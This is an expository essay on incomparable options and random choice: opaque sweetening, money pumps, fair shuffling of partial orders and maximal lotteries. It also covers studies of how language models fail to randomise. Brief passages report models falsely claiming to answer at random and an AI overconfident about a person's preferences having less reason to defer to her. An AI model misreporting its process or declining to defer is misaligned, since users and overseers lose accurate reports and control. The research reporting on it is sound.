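Suppose that the meals score 10 and 6 on the two functions, the arts programme scores 6 and 10, and the lift adds one point to both scores of either option. Driving west then averages 8 on both functions, and driving east averages 9. Under the rule Schoenfield calls "unanimity", you ought to take an option if every function gives it the higher average, so you ought to drive east. She found this rule in every decision theory that anyone had endorsed for such cases at the time.

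Schoenfield rejects the requirement to go east and holds that you may go either way. Whichever office is in the east, you know that a gift to it plus a lift is not better than a gift to the other office, because a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other. You are therefore certain that going east will not lead to a better outcome than going west. Schoenfield argues that averages matter only because they help people to bring about good outcomes when they are uncertain. She describes requiring you to go east when you know that the outcome will be no better as an "expected-value fetish".

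Hare (2010) introduced this kind of puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, in *Take the sugar*. He develops two ways of extending decision theory, one for each answer, and cautiously sides with taking the bonus. One of his arguments is that every reason to go west is also a reason to go east, since either way you will help one of the two programmes. The lift is an extra reason to go east, so you have more reason to go east than west.

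Schoenfield replies that this depends on how one counts reasons. If your reason for going west is to help whichever programme is there, it is not a reason for going east. Reasons also don't always add up, and one should expect an extra reason to make no difference when the options are incomparable. She accepts that many people feel they should give the lift, but suggests that driving west might show bad character without being wrong. People may also be thinking of ordinary cases, where the two outcomes could turn out to be equally good and a bonus would then decide between them.

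In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody gives a version that makes the conflict easier to see. A coin toss has decided which of two boxes holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds a voucher for a beach holiday. The larger box also contains $20.

- The larger box with the $20 is better than the larger box without it, however the coin landed.
- The larger box without the $20 is exactly as good as the smaller one, because they offer the same holidays with the same chances.
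- So the larger box with the $20 is better than the smaller one.

Anyone who agrees with Schoenfield has to reject the second step. Doody explains that they could do so by holding that what matters is how the contents of the boxes actually compare, since you know that one box holds a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday, and these are not equally good. Someone who judges each box only by the chances it offers, however, has no reason to care which holiday is in which box.

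Ralf Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), defends taking the bonus without relying on averages. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcomes a higher chance. The larger box dominates the smaller one. Lederman finds Bader's argument convincing and adds that Hare's theory, the best developed one on which you may leave the bonus, would also allow Mira to refuse a coin toss that wins her a hundred matchsticks or loses her one. Everything in that bet can be compared, so it is hard to see why she should be allowed to refuse it if she is neutral about risk.

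Judging options by their averages also has awkward results. Doody argues in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that critics have been too quick to reject this approach on the grounds that it can require choosing an option that cannot turn out better than the alternative, but that it faces a worse problem. An example adapted from Lederman may illustrate that problem. The farm scores 7 on both functions, and the alternative is a draw with a 55% chance of the same farm with a small debt, scored 6.9, and a 22.5% chance each of music and nursing. The draw averages about 7.4 on both functions, so the theory requires the school-leaver to prefer it, even though it cannot give her anything better than the farm without the debt and will probably give her something worse.

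Schoenfield argues only that it is permissible to leave the bonus. So on either view, if you have already decided to draw lots and can choose between two draws with the same chances, you can take the one with the extra £500.

### Losing by repeated draws

A single toss between music and nursing can't leave the school-leaver with an option worse than one she could have chosen, but several tosses can. Suppose she holds a place on the nursing course with the grant and tosses a coin whenever someone offers her an option that can't be ranked against the one she has.

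She is first offered a place to study music, and tosses a coin. If she keeps nursing with the grant, nothing more happens, because she would refuse plain nursing. If the coin sends her to music, she is next offered a nursing place without a grant. That is incomparable with music, so she tosses again. She ends up with

- nursing with the grant half the time
- music a quarter of the time
- plain nursing a quarter of the time.

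She therefore has a one in four chance of ending up worse off than when she started, although neither option in any toss was worse than the other. If she then pays £400 to have the £500 grant restored, she is back where she began but £400 poorer, and the offers can start again. Economists call such a sequence a money pump.

She could instead have held one weighted draw with a 25% chance of music and a 75% chance of nursing with the grant. Music would have been just as likely, and she would never have lost the grant. That draw scores a quarter of a point more than the two tosses on both functions, which is the amount the tosses wasted.

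More generally, Danan (2010) proves in *Randomization vs. Selection* that people who systematically randomise between incomparable options can be led through a chain of decisions that loses them money, and that they can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting an option instead. Randomising between *equally good* options causes no such loss, according to the paper. In the school-leaver's case, for instance, if music were exactly as good as nursing with the grant, it would be better than nursing without it, so she would turn down the second offer without tossing a coin.

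Choosing deliberately protects her only if her choices are consistent. If she always follows the first function, she will take music and then refuse plain nursing. But if she chooses music and later plain nursing, the sequence that Chang warned about, she loses the grant, just as she would if she had made the same choices by tossing a coin.

A person can prevent the loss by never including in a draw an option that is worse than one she has already given up. This rule applies Chang's restriction on choices to draws. The school-leaver can still toss a coin between music and nursing with the grant. If the result is music, the rule excludes plain nursing from any later draw, and she ends up with one of the two options she began with. Seamus Bradley likewise argues in *Pick the sugar* that a person can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices. His example is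 a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari.

To follow the rule, whoever runs the draw has to know what the person has already given up. Suppose the school-leaver tells an assistant on Monday that she is choosing between music and a nursing course with a grant. It draws music, and she gives up her nursing place. On Friday she asks about music and a nursing course without a grant, and an assistant with no record of the first conversation draws nursing. She ends up with a worse version of the option she gave up, although both draws were fair and between incomparable options. The assistant could have prevented this by asking what she had already turned down, or by listing both options in random order and leaving her to remember the grant.

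## How to put incomparable options in a random order

An assistant that shuffles its list still has to respect any ranking it can justify. Suppose the school-leaver is considering a hospital nursing course with a bursary, the same course without the bursary, and music. The nursing course is better with the bursary than without it, and music is incomparable with both. The assistant could order them in three steps.

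1. Remove every option that is clearly worse than another and of no further use to her.
2. Where one of the remaining options is better than another, list the better one first.
3. Leave the rest to chance.

A draw for a single recommendation should leave out the course without the bursary, but that course may be worth keeping in a list. If few applicants get a bursary, she needs to know she could take the course without one.

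The third step is the difficult one, because there are several ways to leave the rest to chance, and they give music different odds of coming first.

### Partial orders and two ways to draw

Mathematicians call a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked a partial order. "Better than" is a partial order if nothing is better than itself and if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. A full order puts all the options in a single line, and it is compatible with the partial order if no option comes before a better one. A finite list always has at least one compatible order, because the assistant can build one by repeatedly removing an option that has no better option left in the list and placing it next in line.

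Three options can be listed in six orders. Three of these put the course without the bursary above the course with it, so only the other three are compatible. The assistant could make a whole-list draw, picking one of the compatible orders with equal chances. Or it could make a place-by-place draw, filling the first place by an even draw among the options that nothing beats, removing the option drawn, and filling the next place in the same way.

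| Compatible order | Whole-list draw | Place-by-place draw |
|---|---|---|
| Music, nursing with bursary, nursing without | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Nursing with bursary, music, nursing without | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Nursing with bursary, nursing without, music | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Music comes first one time in three under the whole-list draw and one time in two under the place-by-place draw, though both rules sound neutral. The whole-list draw is like shuffling one card marked "music" and two marked "nursing", then assigning the bursary to whichever nursing card comes up first. Music is one of the three cards, so it comes first a third of the time. In the place-by-place draw, nursing without the bursary is left out of the draw for first place, so music is drawn against only one other option.

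The whole-list draw therefore favours an option that has worse versions of itself in the pool. If there were eight worse versions of the bursary course, the whole-list draw would put music first only one time in ten, while the place-by-place draw would still put it first half the time. That seems a good reason to prefer the place-by-place draw when colleges or advertisers can add entries to the pool.

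The two rules agree when the options fall into grades, with everything in a higher grade better than everything in a lower one. Search engines often use such grades. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) proposes that items equally relevant to a query should get equal attention on average. Its ideal is a random draw in which every order that respects the grades is equally likely. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes an evaluation of search systems against the same target. But grades suit tied options rather than incomparable ones. Music cannot share a grade with both nursing courses, because one of those courses is better than the other.

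A third rule is to pick one of the school-leaver's value functions at random and list the options in the order it ranks them. With the two functions used earlier, one favouring creative work and the other security, music would come first half the time and last half the time. Every list would make sense according to one of her value functions. But if she were choosing among music, nursing and a farm that scored 9 on both functions, the farm would always come second, even though it was better for her than a coin toss between the other two.

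This rule resembles a method for options that can be ranked but whose ranking is unknown. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that if there is a certain probability that one candidate has at least as much merit as another, a fair system should treat it at least as well as the other with at least that probability. Two products rated 3.9 and 3.8 stars after ten reviews each should both appear first some of the time, because the reviews are weak evidence about which is better. This method bases the odds on evidence, but no evidence settles how often an assistant should draw the creative function, because she is not uncertain which of the two is correct.

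All of these rules are practical to compute. The whole-list draw takes the most work, since ten options with no ranking among them have more than 3.6 million compatible orders. A program can avoid listing them all by starting from one compatible order and repeatedly swapping incomparable neighbours at random until every compatible order is about equally likely. Haoran Wang (2026), in *Optimal mixing of random-to-random shuffling on linear extensions*, proves that a version which groups these swaps into longer moves needs work proportional to about *n*² log *n* for *n* options, compared with *n*³ log *n* for the standard methods. A program can also make every compatible order exactly equally likely. By the formula in Huber (2025), *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits*, doing this for twenty careers would take about 66,000 operations on average, which is very little for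 a computer.

### Splitting one career into two

None of these methods determines what counts as one option, so the odds can change when somebody divides the same options differently. If an assistant draws one career evenly from music, nursing and farming, nursing has one chance in three. If it lists hospital nursing and community nursing separately, and neither is better, the chance of drawing some kind of nursing rises to one in two, while music and farming fall to one in four each. With eight kinds of nursing, the chance of drawing one of them would be 80%.

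The place-by-place draw doesn't help here, because nothing beats either kind of nursing. Language models make the problem more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when a model generates candidate answers, one substantive answer can appear in many forms, and the number of forms is often arbitrary. An assistant that built its pool by asking a model for careers could get "nurse", "ward nurse" and "registered nurse" but only one entry for farming.

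One remedy is to draw a group first, then an option within it. Music, nursing and farming would each have one chance in three again, and each kind of nursing would have one in six. But the odds depend on how somebody defines the groups. If the assistant grouped the careers by whether they need further study, nursing and music would be together and farming would have one chance in two. Grouping by occupation seems more natural to most people, but it is still a choice, and a careers service run by a hospital might group the careers differently from one run by a farmers' union.

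The assistant could also measure how similar the options are instead of sorting them into fixed groups. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses this idea in training language models on people's comparisons of answers. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-duplicates split the weight of one region between them.

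The same weights could set the odds of a draw. Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how much of the working day is spent alone, with hospital nursing at 0.1 and music at 0.9. Half of the scale is closer to nursing and half is closer to music, so each has a 50% chance. Adding community nursing at 0.2 raises the total chance of nursing to 55%, whereas an even draw among the three options would raise it to 67%. If community nursing were at 0.11, the total would be only 50.5%.

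This handles duplicates well, but the scale now affects the odds. On a pay scale with nursing at 0.6 and music at 0.2, nursing would have a 60% chance even before anyone divided it into separate options. Halpern and colleagues make the same criticism of the method in training, where designers no longer have to detect duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close.

### Maximal lotteries

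Voting theorists face a similar problem when several nearly identical candidates stand for election. They call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In the 1960s, Germain Kreweras proposed a method called maximal lotteries, which chooses a winner at random, with odds that depend on the voters' preferences.

A lottery is maximal if, when one option is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many voters prefer the first option as prefer the second. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. With three options, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal majorities, each has a one in three chance.

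Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that, under mild background conditions, this is the only method that satisfies two requirements. First, if two groups of voters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Second, clones share the chance that one of them would have had alone, in the proportions the method would give them if they were the only options. For example, if an option would have a chance of ½, and the method would divide the chances between its two versions as ⅔ and ⅓, the versions get ⅓ and ⅙. The arithmetic is the same as when drawing among groups first, but here the voters' rankings define the groups.

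In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues propose training language models this way. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model to score highly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Gemma 2, on 2,048 simulated comparisons and asked them for their favourite colour. When the simulated people's preferences among red, green and blue went in a circle, the usual method produced a model that always chose green, while a method that approximates maximal lotteries produced one that chose each colour about a third of the time.

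Another of their experiments shows how a clone can change which option wins. Three people in five ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. The usual method made the model answer red almost every time, although most people preferred blue. When the experimenters removed green, the model answered blue. The maximal-lottery method gave blue with or without green. Everyone had ranked green directly below red, so green was a worse clone of red, and including it made red win under the usual method. The extra nursing courses help the bursary course in the same way in a whole-list draw.

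These experiments used three colours and invented voters, so they show that the method can work but not how it would affect a full-sized assistant. The method also protects only against exact clones. Hospital and community nursing would stop being clones if even one voter ranked farming between them, and Halpern and colleagues report that near-duplicates can change a maximal lottery however similar they are.

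A bigger difficulty is that the school-leaver is one person. Her value functions could stand in for voters, but the creative function ranks music higher and the security function ranks nursing higher, so music and nursing tie. By Brandl and Brandt's definition, every mixture of music and the bursary course is then maximal, including one that gives music a probability of 1. The method rules out the course without the bursary but does not determine the odds for the other two. Describing her values with one more function that ranks music first would make music win every time. Elections count each voter once, but there is no such rule for counting the ways one person might weigh her values.

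Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that the method is also sensitive to how much each group of people counts. Using votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, they found that the maximal lottery put all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest on average but left a large gap for users of some languages. Their alternative, the robust lottery, makes the worst result for any group as good as possible, and divided the weight among four models.

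For the school-leaver's two functions, a robust lottery would give music and the bursary course even odds, because any other odds would be worse by one of the functions. Adding a copy of either function would not change the odds. This is the best argument from voting theory for an even draw between two incomparable options. However, the method uses only how each function ranks the options, not the scores, so it would give no chance to the farm that scored 9 on both functions.

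### How much attention each place gets

If every option appears in the list, chance decides only how much attention each one gets. Researchers who study search engines often assume that attention falls with place *k* according to

1 ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *k*).

The first three places then get 1, 0.63 and 0.50. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) presents this as one possible scale. People may read a three-item answer from an assistant quite differently from a page of search results.

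On this scale, if an assistant always lists music, nursing and farming in that order, music gets twice as much attention as farming. If the assistant makes every order equally likely, each option gets an average of (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) ÷ 3, or about 0.71, over many users. The options would still get equal attention on a different scale, though the average would change. Diaz and colleagues also use a model in which attention falls by the same proportion at each place. If it halved each time, the average for every option would be about 0.58.

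Small differences in merit can produce large differences in attention. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine six job applicants: three men whom 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find relevant, and three women at 77%, 76% and 75%. The men's average relevance is only three percentage points higher, but when the applicants are ranked in that order, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims report this gap as 30%, though their formula gives about 45%.

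On the attention scale, the choice between the two ways of drawing from a partial order makes a fairly small difference if readers look at the whole list. In the example with the bursary, music gets 0.71 on average under the whole-list draw and 0.78 under the place-by-place draw. The bursary course gets 0.88 and 0.82, and the course without the bursary gets 0.54 and 0.53. The choice matters more if readers take whichever option comes first, because a third of them then choose music under the whole-list draw and half do under the place-by-place draw.

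All these averages are over many users. Each school-leaver sees only one order, in which one option gets 1 and another 0.50. Equal averages matter to colleges and employers, if they have any claim to equal treatment, but they do not make the answer she sees more balanced. To do that, an assistant would have to reduce the effect of order itself, for instance by giving each career the same amount of detail and setting them side by side.

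### Matching, repeating and checking the draw

Elster noted that somebody has to decide which outcome of the draw stands for which option. That decision is harmless only if the device is fair, and a language model asked to choose at random may not be. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked models to choose between options that had arbitrary labels and were equally good. One version of Cohere's Command model chose the label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. In all 50 of its usable answers, Grok 3 chose the option listed first. If an assistant drew lots between careers by asking the Command model for a label, whoever gave music the label "RV" would almost certainly have decided the result. An assistant can avoid this problem by using an ordinary random number generator.

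The company must also decide how often to draw. If it makes a fresh draw for every question, a school-leaver who asks three times has about a 30% chance of never seeing music first and a 4% chance of seeing it first every time. If it makes one fixed draw per user, a third of users see music first every time they ask. The average over all users is 0.71 either way, but fresh draws also even out what each user sees. A fixed order is easier to refer back to. It is also safer when the assistant draws a *recommendation*, because fresh recommendations could lead her through a losing sequence like the one in which she gave up the grant.

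The company could also rotate through the six orders instead of drawing lots, giving each new user the next one. Each career would then come first almost exactly a third of the time, but anyone who knew the sequence could predict which order each user would see.

If the assistant does not say that the order is random, she may reasonably take the first option as a recommendation. "In random order" would also be misleading if the list included both nursing courses, because the assistant always puts the one with the bursary higher. It would be more accurate to say that the course with the bursary is better than the same course without one, and that the order is otherwise random. She would also need to know how the assistant chose the pool.

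An outsider can check the odds by asking the same question many times, if the assistant makes a fresh draw each time. In 300 answers about music and the two nursing courses, the whole-list draw should put music first about 100 times, and the place-by-place draw should do so about 150 times. Chance would rarely move either count by more than 20, so the outsider could tell which rule the company uses.

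People judge randomness poorly when they see only a few results. Elster cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's suggestion that, of the twenty basic patterns that six coin tosses can produce, only heads-tails-tails-heads-tails-heads looks really random. If the school-leaver asks three times, the same career will come first every time in one case out of nine, and she may suspect a fix. The company might be tempted to prevent such runs, but that would make its order partly predictable. Elster suspects that university examiners do something similar when they vary their topics from year to year, which students could exploit.

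She could check her own draw if neither she nor the company controlled it alone. The company would first fix the numbered list of careers and publish a coded version of a secret number that nobody could decode. She would then enter her own number, and a published formula would combine the two numbers to produce the order. Once the company revealed its number, she could repeat the calculation.

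## Whether AI systems can recognise incomparable options and draw lots

An assistant that draws lots only between incomparable options must first distinguish them from equal options and from options whose ranking it does not know. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot do this, because developers design them to find the best option.

### One weighted score

The most common method is to score each option on several aims, weight the aims and add up the results. Suppose an assistant gives music 9 for creative work and 3 for security, and gives nursing 3 and 9. If *w* is the weight on creative work, then

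- music scores 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*)
- nursing scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*).

For any value of *w*, either one career scores higher or they tie. They tie at *w* = ½, with 6 points each. But a grant that raises nursing's security to 10 raises its total to 6.5, putting it ahead of music, so the assistant was treating the two careers as equally good. No value of *w* leaves them unranked both before and after a small improvement. Wang's general point is that using a single score assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

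Some systems instead list every undominated option, meaning one that no other option beats on one aim without losing on another. Music and nursing would both be on the list. So would both options in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust or having a piece of cake, because the cake does better on taste, although nobody finds that choice hard. The list also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. If one bundle of fruit has more apples and another has more oranges, neither dominates the other, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or can't compare them.

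Wang argues that an even split in a model's output probabilities does not establish that the choice is hard. If a model gives music and nursing a 50% chance each, the options may instead be equally good, or the model may lack information, for instance about the farm's debts.

### Several scores and a rule of unanimity

As a remedy, Wang proposes building several value functions into the agent as reward models (programs that score options) with different but permissible weights. One option would count as better than another only if all the models agreed. Here are three such models for the school-leaver.

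| Weight on creative work | Music | Nursing | Nursing with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The models rank music and nursing differently. This is still true after the grant, because the last model still ranks music higher, so the agent passes the small improvement test. With a much larger grant, worth more than three points of security, all the models would rank nursing higher.

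The result depends on which weights count as permissible. If they ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, the small grant would make nursing better than music. Wang thinks ethics experts could all agree that several weightings are permissible and none is uniquely correct, but someone would still have to decide where the range ends.

The same three models could also describe an assistant that doesn't know how much the school-leaver cares about creative work. Wang distinguishes the remedy from robust optimisation, an engineering method which assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown. The weights come from different sources in the two approaches, but the agent's scores would look the same. An assistant could partly distinguish ignorance from incomparability by asking her questions and dropping the weights that her answers rule out. If the remaining models still disagreed after it had asked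 every useful question, incomparability would be the more likely explanation. Wang presents the remedy as a concept, has not tested whether it is feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score.

### Training data that force a preference

People who compare answers to train reward models usually have to pick one from each pair. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if someone has to choose between answers she finds incomparable, a system that learns from her choices will model her as irrational. From the same pair, she might pick the answer about music on Monday and the one about nursing on Friday. A system built on the assumption that she can rank all answers has to count at least one of those picks as a mistake.

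This could affect whether an AI system defers to a person, as well as the quality of its advice. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues study, the system learns a person's preferences and then decides whether to act or to let her decide. If it is too certain of what she wants and treats her as irrational, it has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems need to represent both their own uncertainty and her incomplete preferences.

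A single pick can also have several explanations. Wang notes that someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking. Developers could add an "incomparable" button, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and a small group of trained experts would not represent everyone else. Developers might do better to use the small improvement test, showing the people who compare answers the same pair again with one answer slightly improved. This requires no philosophical vocabulary, though it would not rule out that they simply don't know which answer is better.

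### Whether a language model is choosing

Wang also doubts that language models make choices at all. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona predicts what a decision-maker might write. Good weather and cheap wine are not its objectives, and it is hard to find any internal process that amounts to weighing them. Many studies still treat a model's answers as choices, but the economic studies assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. According to Wang, no study has shown a language model identifying options as incomparable.

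This objection matters less for an adviser than for a machine that acts by itself. The school-leaver needs a correct description of her options, not an assistant with its own objectives. A model can write, without weighing anything, that neither career is better and that they are not equal, much as a textbook can. Whether it would write this about the right pairs is still an open question. A tester could ask about music and nursing, then ask again with the grant added to nursing. If the first answer was that the careers were equally good and the second was that the grant did not make nursing the better one, the answers would be inconsistent.

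### What happens when a language model picks at random

A language model calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, and ordinary software then draws one according to those probabilities. Most answers therefore involve chance, but the probabilities come from training, which nobody designed to make options such as careers equally likely. If the model reasons before it answers, it may also settle on an option while reasoning, and the draw of the final word then doesn't affect the choice.

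Telling the model to choose evenly does not reliably work. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who noticed this could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against an even draw.

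*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models each simulate 50 coin tosses per language, with reasoning turned off. In 50 tosses, a fair coin would usually come up heads between 36% and 64% of the time. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. Two school-leavers who asked the same assistant in different languages could therefore face quite different odds.

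Zheng and colleagues also wrote 100 text problems whose options gave no reason to prefer one over another. On average, Sonnet 4.6 chose its most frequent option 57 percentage points more often than an even split would give, and Grok 4 Fast chose its own 23 points more often. With only 50 trials, a fair draw would show an excess of about 6 points by chance. Replacing the labels A to D with Greek letters or shapes only moved the bias to other options.

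Language models are also poor at picking numbers at random. Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer every time it was asked for a whole number from −10 to 10. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that models strongly favour 7, as people do. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3, with its reasoning turned off, always answered 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100.

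*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of lists, which is closest to what an assistant would randomise. It asked models 100 times each to shuffle short lists, most of them about as long as the school-leaver's, and checked how often each item came first. The test was lenient, because a fair shuffle would fail it only about once in 10,000 attempts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on every list. The best models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and the very small Qwen3.5 2B, passed on about 37% of the lists, while an ordinary random number generator passed on all of them. If a company asked one of these models to shuffle music, nursing and farming, one career would probably come first far too often.

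A model's statement that it chose at random is poor evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases where two models had to choose between options in tests of social bias and claimed to be answering randomly. Depending on the model and the test, between 65% and 98% of those answers went the same way, whereas random answers would have split about evenly.

Some of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training, which turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, Qwen3-8B put 66% of the probability on one digit. The version without the later training gave every digit a probability of between 5% and 14%. Developers train assistants to give good answers consistently. This is useful when one answer is correct, but it can make a random pick much less random.

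The figures describe only the versions tested, and companies have released newer models since. Reasoning also raised the scores of three models on *UnpredictaBench*'s text and code problems by one to four percentage points and left a fourth model's score unchanged.

### How an arbitrary pick becomes a common one

An assistant that tends to name music first has the same tendency with every school-leaver who asks. This might balance out if other companies' assistants tended to name different options first, but models from different companies can share the same tendency.

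In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models to write 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, and to make seven coat colours equally likely. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. Green was also the most common colour for three other models, and red was for the other two. If equal numbers of people used the six models, 48% of the coats would be green and under 3% black, compared with about 14% each in an even draw. Someone who distrusted one assistant and asked another would often get green again.

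Assistants' favourites differ more in other tasks. When Zhao and colleagues asked models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answer in a random position, GPT-4o put it at B 47% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B put it at C 55% of the time. How far assistants agree about careers therefore has to be measured.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the much broader claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this is a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters.

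In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute three central results of the original study. They found that several methods of analysis contradict the two clusters. They also object that the study compared the similarity of answers to the same request with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Two answers about what to do after school will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about tax law, even if one recommends music and the other nursing. With a stricter comparison, some extra similarity remained. Finally, they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, whereas the original study had concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. They leave open whether the hivemind exists.

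For the school-leaver, whether assistants rank careers similarly matters more than whether they use similar wording. Twenty assistants could each describe nursing differently and still all put it first. A useful study would record which careers each assistant names and which it puts first.

### Random numbers from outside the model

A company can avoid most of these problems by shuffling the list with an ordinary random number generator before the model writes the answer. The model then only has to keep the order it receives.

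Letting the model run the generator itself is riskier. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a tool for running code, and the models wrote programs that called a standard random function. But the programs usually set no seed, or starting value. Each run began in a fresh copy of the tool, apparently with the same seed, so the result was the same every time. The results became reliable when the models followed an instruction to use the current time as the seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed it well, but Gemini 2.5 did not always do so. Requests made at almost the same moment could still produce similar results.

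Models are much better at using a random number supplied to them. Given 0.64, a model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into three equal parts, find that 0.64 lies in the middle part, and name the second career on the list. With supplied numbers, Qwen3 models of four billion parameters or more produced digits that passed a test for even distribution, but smaller ones failed. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models access to a generator that remembers its state between requests.

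*Verbalized rejection sampling* also takes its randomness from outside the model. Suppose a company wants a model to name music a quarter of the time and nursing the rest. A program tosses a fair coin between the two and gives the result to the model. The model should accept nursing every time and music one time in three, and the program tosses again whenever the model rejects a result. On average, six tosses should produce three accepted results for nursing and one for music, which is the intended ratio.

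In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four models with 101 different probabilities. When they asked Llama 3.1 directly for an outcome, its frequencies were wrong by about 20 percentage points on average. The method reduced the average error to about 6 points, and it cut the error by more than half in most cases across the four models. For an even draw, however, the model should accept every toss, so the company may as well use the coin alone.

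### Better instructions and randomness from within

Xiao and colleagues roughly halved Llama 3.1's error by stating the chances of both outcomes in the prompt instead of only one, but the best wording differed from model to model. Asking for longer reasoning sometimes increased the error.

Having the model state the intended probabilities first is not enough either. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* reports that a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat the figure if asked, but the probabilities it uses to produce an outcome don't match. Gu and colleagues found that models described the right distribution in their reasoning and then failed to sample from it. Stating the probabilities would help if a separate program then made the draw.

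In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string of characters and then use it to choose. The model might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. For "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 stand for music, nursing and the farm, the model picks music, because dividing 243 by three leaves 0.

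The sum can be fair even when the characters are not. Suppose the characters are independent, and let *d* measure how far the remainders for a single character are from an even split. For three options and a string of *n* characters, Misaki and Akiba prove that no option's chance differs from one third by more than

(√2 ÷ 2) × (2*d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a single character gave a remainder of 0 about 63% of the time and each other remainder about 18% of the time, *d* would be 0.3. With a string of ten such characters, each career's chance of being chosen would be within half a percentage point of one in three.

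In practice the method came close to an even split. DeepSeek-R1 chose among rock, paper and scissors in ten runs of 100 trials. With the method, its score on a measure of distance from an even split fell from 106 to 5, compared with about 3 for a random number generator. The method works less well for small models, which can get the arithmetic wrong, and for models that use only the first character of the string.

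A model's strings can also contain repeated patterns, which breaks the assumption of independence. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this weakness and proposes comparing two strings by explicit arithmetic. The paper avoids outside generators on the grounds that a model that needs one "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability." Avoiding them is reasonable in research into what models can do, but the school-leaver gains nothing from having the model generate its own randomness.

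### Variety is a different aim from even chances

An external random number generator can choose only among the careers the model lists. If a student asks what to do after school and the model doesn't list farming, the draw can't select it.

Methods that make answers more varied might help. Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 each question eight times and counted how many answers were really different. With random strings, the average rose from 4.7 to 6.2 for one set of questions and from 4.1 to 5.9 for product recommendations. Rewording the question each time worked just as well for the recommendations. Other methods change the training. DivPO teaches models to favour answers that are good but rare, and DARLING adds a reward for differing from other answers.

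An assistant can give varied answers without giving each option an even chance. If it named music 80% of the time and a different unusual career each remaining time, music would still dominate. Abaskohi and colleagues compared seven models and found that those with more varied answers were, if anything, slightly worse at matching a required distribution. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers and scored lowest for matching. Varied answers can also include clearly worse careers, which would have to be left out of the draw.

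### Random choice for safety and for representing opinion

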